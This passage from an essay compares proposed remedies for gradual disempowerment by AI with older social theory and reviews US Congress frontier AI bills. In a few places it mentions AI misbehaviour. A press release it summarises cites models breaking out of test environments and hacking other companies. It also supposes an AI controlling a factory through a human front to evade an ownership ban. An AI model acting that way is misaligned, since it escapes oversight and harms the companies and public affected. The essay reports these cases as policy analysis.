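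Polanyi wanted to take labour out of the market. Employers and workers would still make contracts, but public bodies and unions would settle hours, conditions and the basic wage. This protects people firms want to hire, but if firms don't want to hire anyone, a decent legal wage gives them one more reason to use machines. A government would then have to pay for jobs or reserve them for people.

Weber wanted members of parliament to have the right to investigate the administration. He thought officials held their power largely by keeping information to themselves, so committees needed to question them under oath and hear outside experts. He expected officials would usually explain themselves properly if they knew an inquiry was possible. The remedy works on people because they can be embarrassed or dismissed. Questioning an AI system puts no such pressure on the system, though it can put pressure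 on the company that runs it.

The social critic Ivan Illich came closest to proposing a limit on technology itself. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he argued that tools, in which he included schools and hospitals, help people up to a threshold and then begin to make them dependent. He said a product had a "radical monopoly" when it removed the alternatives to using it. Cars, for instance, spread a city out until nobody can walk to work. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same effect when they say people who avoid AI may struggle to take part in culture. Illich wanted citizens to limit how powerful their tools could become, and in *Energy and Equity* he suggested holding traffic to about the speed of a bicycle.

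Winner was warier of remedies, because he had noticed that easy ones are soon turned into products to sell. He still offered three rules for design. Non-experts should be able to understand a technology, people should be able to change it later, and a technology that creates more dependency should count as worse. He also proposed "epistemological Luddism", in which people disconnect part of a system for a while to learn how it has affected them. A group might agree to give up television or the telephone and record what they missed, then decide whether to take it back and on what terms. He admitted that disconnecting an important system would most likely cause confusion, but thought people would learn from it.

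That experiment would suit AI rather well. A tax office that switched off its AI for a week each year would learn which decisions its staff could still make, and the staff would keep some practice. The experiment would also measure dependence better than AI's share of GDP does. It gets harder to run every year that the office relies on AI, so it would have to start early.

Ellul is the exception among these writers. In *Effective Resistance to Technology*, presented at a conference on Ellul's work, Winner (2024) argued that Ellul offers no practical strategy. Ellul called for a rebellion in which "everything must be initiated", but never named a device that people should refuse or a better one they should build. Marx, by comparison, supplemented *Capital* with shorter works, such as the *Communist Manifesto*, in which he told readers what to do. Ellul turned to Christian faith instead of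 describing an alternative.

Compared with Ellul's work, then, almost any concrete proposal would count as a new conclusion. But he offered none because he thought people could not keep the good techniques and refuse the bad. Winner tells a story that seems to fit his view. In the 1770s, Indigenous people at San Luis Obispo in California set fire to the straw roofs of the Spanish mission, and the priests rebuilt the roofs in clay. Anyone who proposes to control AI with better technology has to explain why that technology won't similarly strengthen the system it is meant to control.

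### The recommendations side by side

The table compares each AI proposal with its nearest precedent in these writers' work. "Same" means the older remedy would do the same job, and "adapted" means AI changes that remedy in some important way.

| Proposal | Nearest precedent | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence, for example with an index | Winner's test of dependency | Adapted | He judged one technology at a time, and an index would cover a whole society |
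| Require human oversight of critical decisions | Weber's parliamentary inquiries | Adapted | The overseer questions a machine, and may need another machine to do it |
| Tax AI revenue and pay people | The welfare state that Meade and Belloc discussed | Same | Both writers thought it left people too dependent or property too concentrated |
| Give people shares in AI companies | Meade's property-owning democracy | Same | He proposed it for automation |
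| Subsidise human work | Polanyi on taking labour out of the market | Adapted | He set terms for workers whom employers wanted |
| Make AI output understandable | Winner's first design rule | Same | The rule already covers any technology |
| Speed up democratic processes | Weber's parliament | Adapted | He wanted better-informed control, not faster control |
| Ecosystem alignment | Polanyi on putting the economy back under society's control | Same | The aim is his, and researchers have yet to supply a method |
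| Cap how capable AI becomes | Illich's limits on tools | Adapted | He limited physical power and institutions, which are easier to observe |
| Restrict AI's ownership of assets | None of these writers | New | Their machines could not own anything |
| Provide AI delegates | None of these writers | New | Their machines could not argue for anyone |
| Shape whom an AI serves | None of these writers | New | Their machines had no loyalties |

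Most of the table counts against the defence. Where AI researchers recommend taxes, wider ownership or systems that people can understand, they reach the same conclusions as social theorists, so their conclusions can't excuse the reinvention. The last three rows support the defence better, though a critic can reply that these ideas also have precedents outside the work of the usual authors.

### Testing the three proposals marked new

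The critic is right about ownership. Medieval kings also worried about owners that were not human and never died. When an English landholder died, his lord could collect a payment from the heir and, if the heir was a child, take the income from the land. A monastery never died, so once it held the land the lord got neither. In 1279 Edward I's Statute of Mortmain, or "dead hand", prohibited transferring land to monasteries. Early American lawmakers limited business corporations for partly similar reasons. A New York law of 1811 let manufacturers incorporate easily, but only for twenty years and with no more than $100,000 of capital.

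The history of these limits is useful because it shows how people got around them. The king sold exemptions, and landholders gave land to friends who held it for a monastery. American states dropped their limits as they competed to attract companies. An AI that could not legally own a factory could still control one through a human front or a company with a single obedient director. A ban would therefore need rules about control as well as title, and some way to stop countries from competing to offer the most lenient law. The proposal adapts a very old one, and researchers who treat it as new will probably have to rediscover its loopholes.

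The argument about AI delegates is stronger. People have long hired lawyers and elected representatives, and in *Political Parties* (1911) the sociologist Robert Michels explained why representatives drift away from those they represent. He studied socialist parties, which were strongly committed to equality, and found that a few leaders ran them anyway. The leaders had the expertise, controlled the party newspapers and came to enjoy their position, and the members were mostly content to leave the work to them.

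An AI delegate could avoid some of this. It has no career to protect, and software is cheap enough for each person to have a delegate. No earlier reformer could have promised everybody a full-time representative. But the gap in expertise between people and their delegates would be much wider than the one between Michels's leaders and members, and people would have even less reason to check the work. A company that supplied delegates to millions would also have more influence than any party newspaper did.

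The delegate also needs something to bargain with. Suppose a worker's labour is worth 100 a day to a firm and she could live on 40. A good negotiator might get her 90 when she would have got only 50 herself. If her labour is worth nothing to the firm, even the best negotiator can't get her anything for it. Delegates could strengthen explicit alignment by making votes, lawsuits and purchases more effective. The recommendation is new, but it doesn't solve the hardest part of the problem, because delegates can't restore implicit alignment.

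Shaping whom an AI serves has a partial precedent in military oaths. American officers swear to support the Constitution and do not pledge loyalty to the president personally. By contrast, German soldiers began swearing personal obedience to Adolf Hitler in August 1934. Governments have long understood that they can design whom an armed force is loyal to. Winner extended the point to machines, arguing that different political ideals need different technologies, and that people who want self-governing citizens should build technologies that suit that ideal.

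But an oath depends on the conscience an officer already has, and officers have broken oaths for good reasons and bad. A developer can try to train an AI to serve its user over its maker, or to refuse illegal orders from anybody, and can test thousands of copies to see whether the training worked. No earlier writer in the table had a remedy of this kind, because none expected a tool whose loyalties somebody could choose. This is the best defence against the charge of reinvention, because the new remedy follows from a real difference in the danger.

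Even here, an old book that Winner retells at length, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, contains a useful objection. The creature promises to leave humanity alone if Victor Frankenstein builds him a companion. Victor starts work, then realises that the companion might not keep a promise made before she existed. Developers who use one generation of AI to help build the next have the same difficulty. The successor to a loyal system may not be loyal, and the people checking it may understand it less well than they understood its predecessor.

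### Whether anyone has capped a technology for structural reasons

Illich proposed limiting powerful tools because they make people dependent even when they work perfectly. Governments have rarely accepted that reason. They limit drugs, pesticides and aircraft because these can injure people. They have come closest to a structural limit in arms control, where they have sometimes restrained a weapon because competition to build it was ruinous for all of them.

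In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to hold their battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3 by total weight, with smaller allowances for France and Italy. Each navy might have liked more battleships, but none wanted an arms race. The limits held for about fourteen years, until Japan withdrew. In the meantime, the navies competed in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

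A cap on AI could fail in the same way. Battleships are enormous and take years to build, so rivals could count them. Governments can also count large data centres fairly well, but a limit on computing power would push developers towards better algorithms, which are much harder to inspect. A limit on what AI can do would avoid that problem if testers could measure capabilities reliably and developers couldn't hide them. So the idea of a cap has a real precedent, which is more useful than Illich for working out how to write one.

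### What Congress has proposed

A defence that depends on new action is weaker if nobody acts. The three frontier AI proposals before the US Congress show how little of the structural argument has reached lawmakers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

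*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, describes the dangers behind the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs points to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and she lists threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. The outline requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and it provides emergency powers for use against a "serious and immediate danger". Jacobs's Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants developers to show that they have done the necessary preparation before their systems go into wide use.

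Gradual disempowerment would trigger hardly any of the powers meant for accidents, misuse and the loss of control over a particular system, because it is serious but never immediate, and no single event in it would belong in an incident report. Liability for unintended actions would not help either, because a firm that replaces its staff with AI does so intentionally.

Winner described this approach as that of most reformers, who think that technology requires legislation and so weigh its risks and costs and write rules to distribute them fairly. He thought that technology already is legislation, because it settles how people live and work before any parliament votes. He also doubted that regulating how people use a technology matters as much as deciding whether to use it at all, and feared that regulators might only put "a more elegant administrative facade" on existing practice. That is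 too harsh on these proposals, since a licence that the government can refuse does affect whether people use a model. But the reasons for refusing one would concern the model's safety.

The three proposals do contain some structural reasoning. Jacobs's argument that "no industry gets to police itself" is about incentives and would hold even if everyone in the industry meant well. All three proposals also leave states free to pass stronger laws, so more than one authority can act, as Weber would have advised. The government evaluators resemble his parliamentary investigators because they would give officials information that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

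The SAFE AI Act's power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow comes closest to a remedy for gradual disempowerment, because it could delay the process whatever the sponsors' reasons for wanting it. But if Congress tied the power to dangerous capabilities such as hacking, a regulator probably could not use it against a model that posed a risk only because it did people's jobs well.
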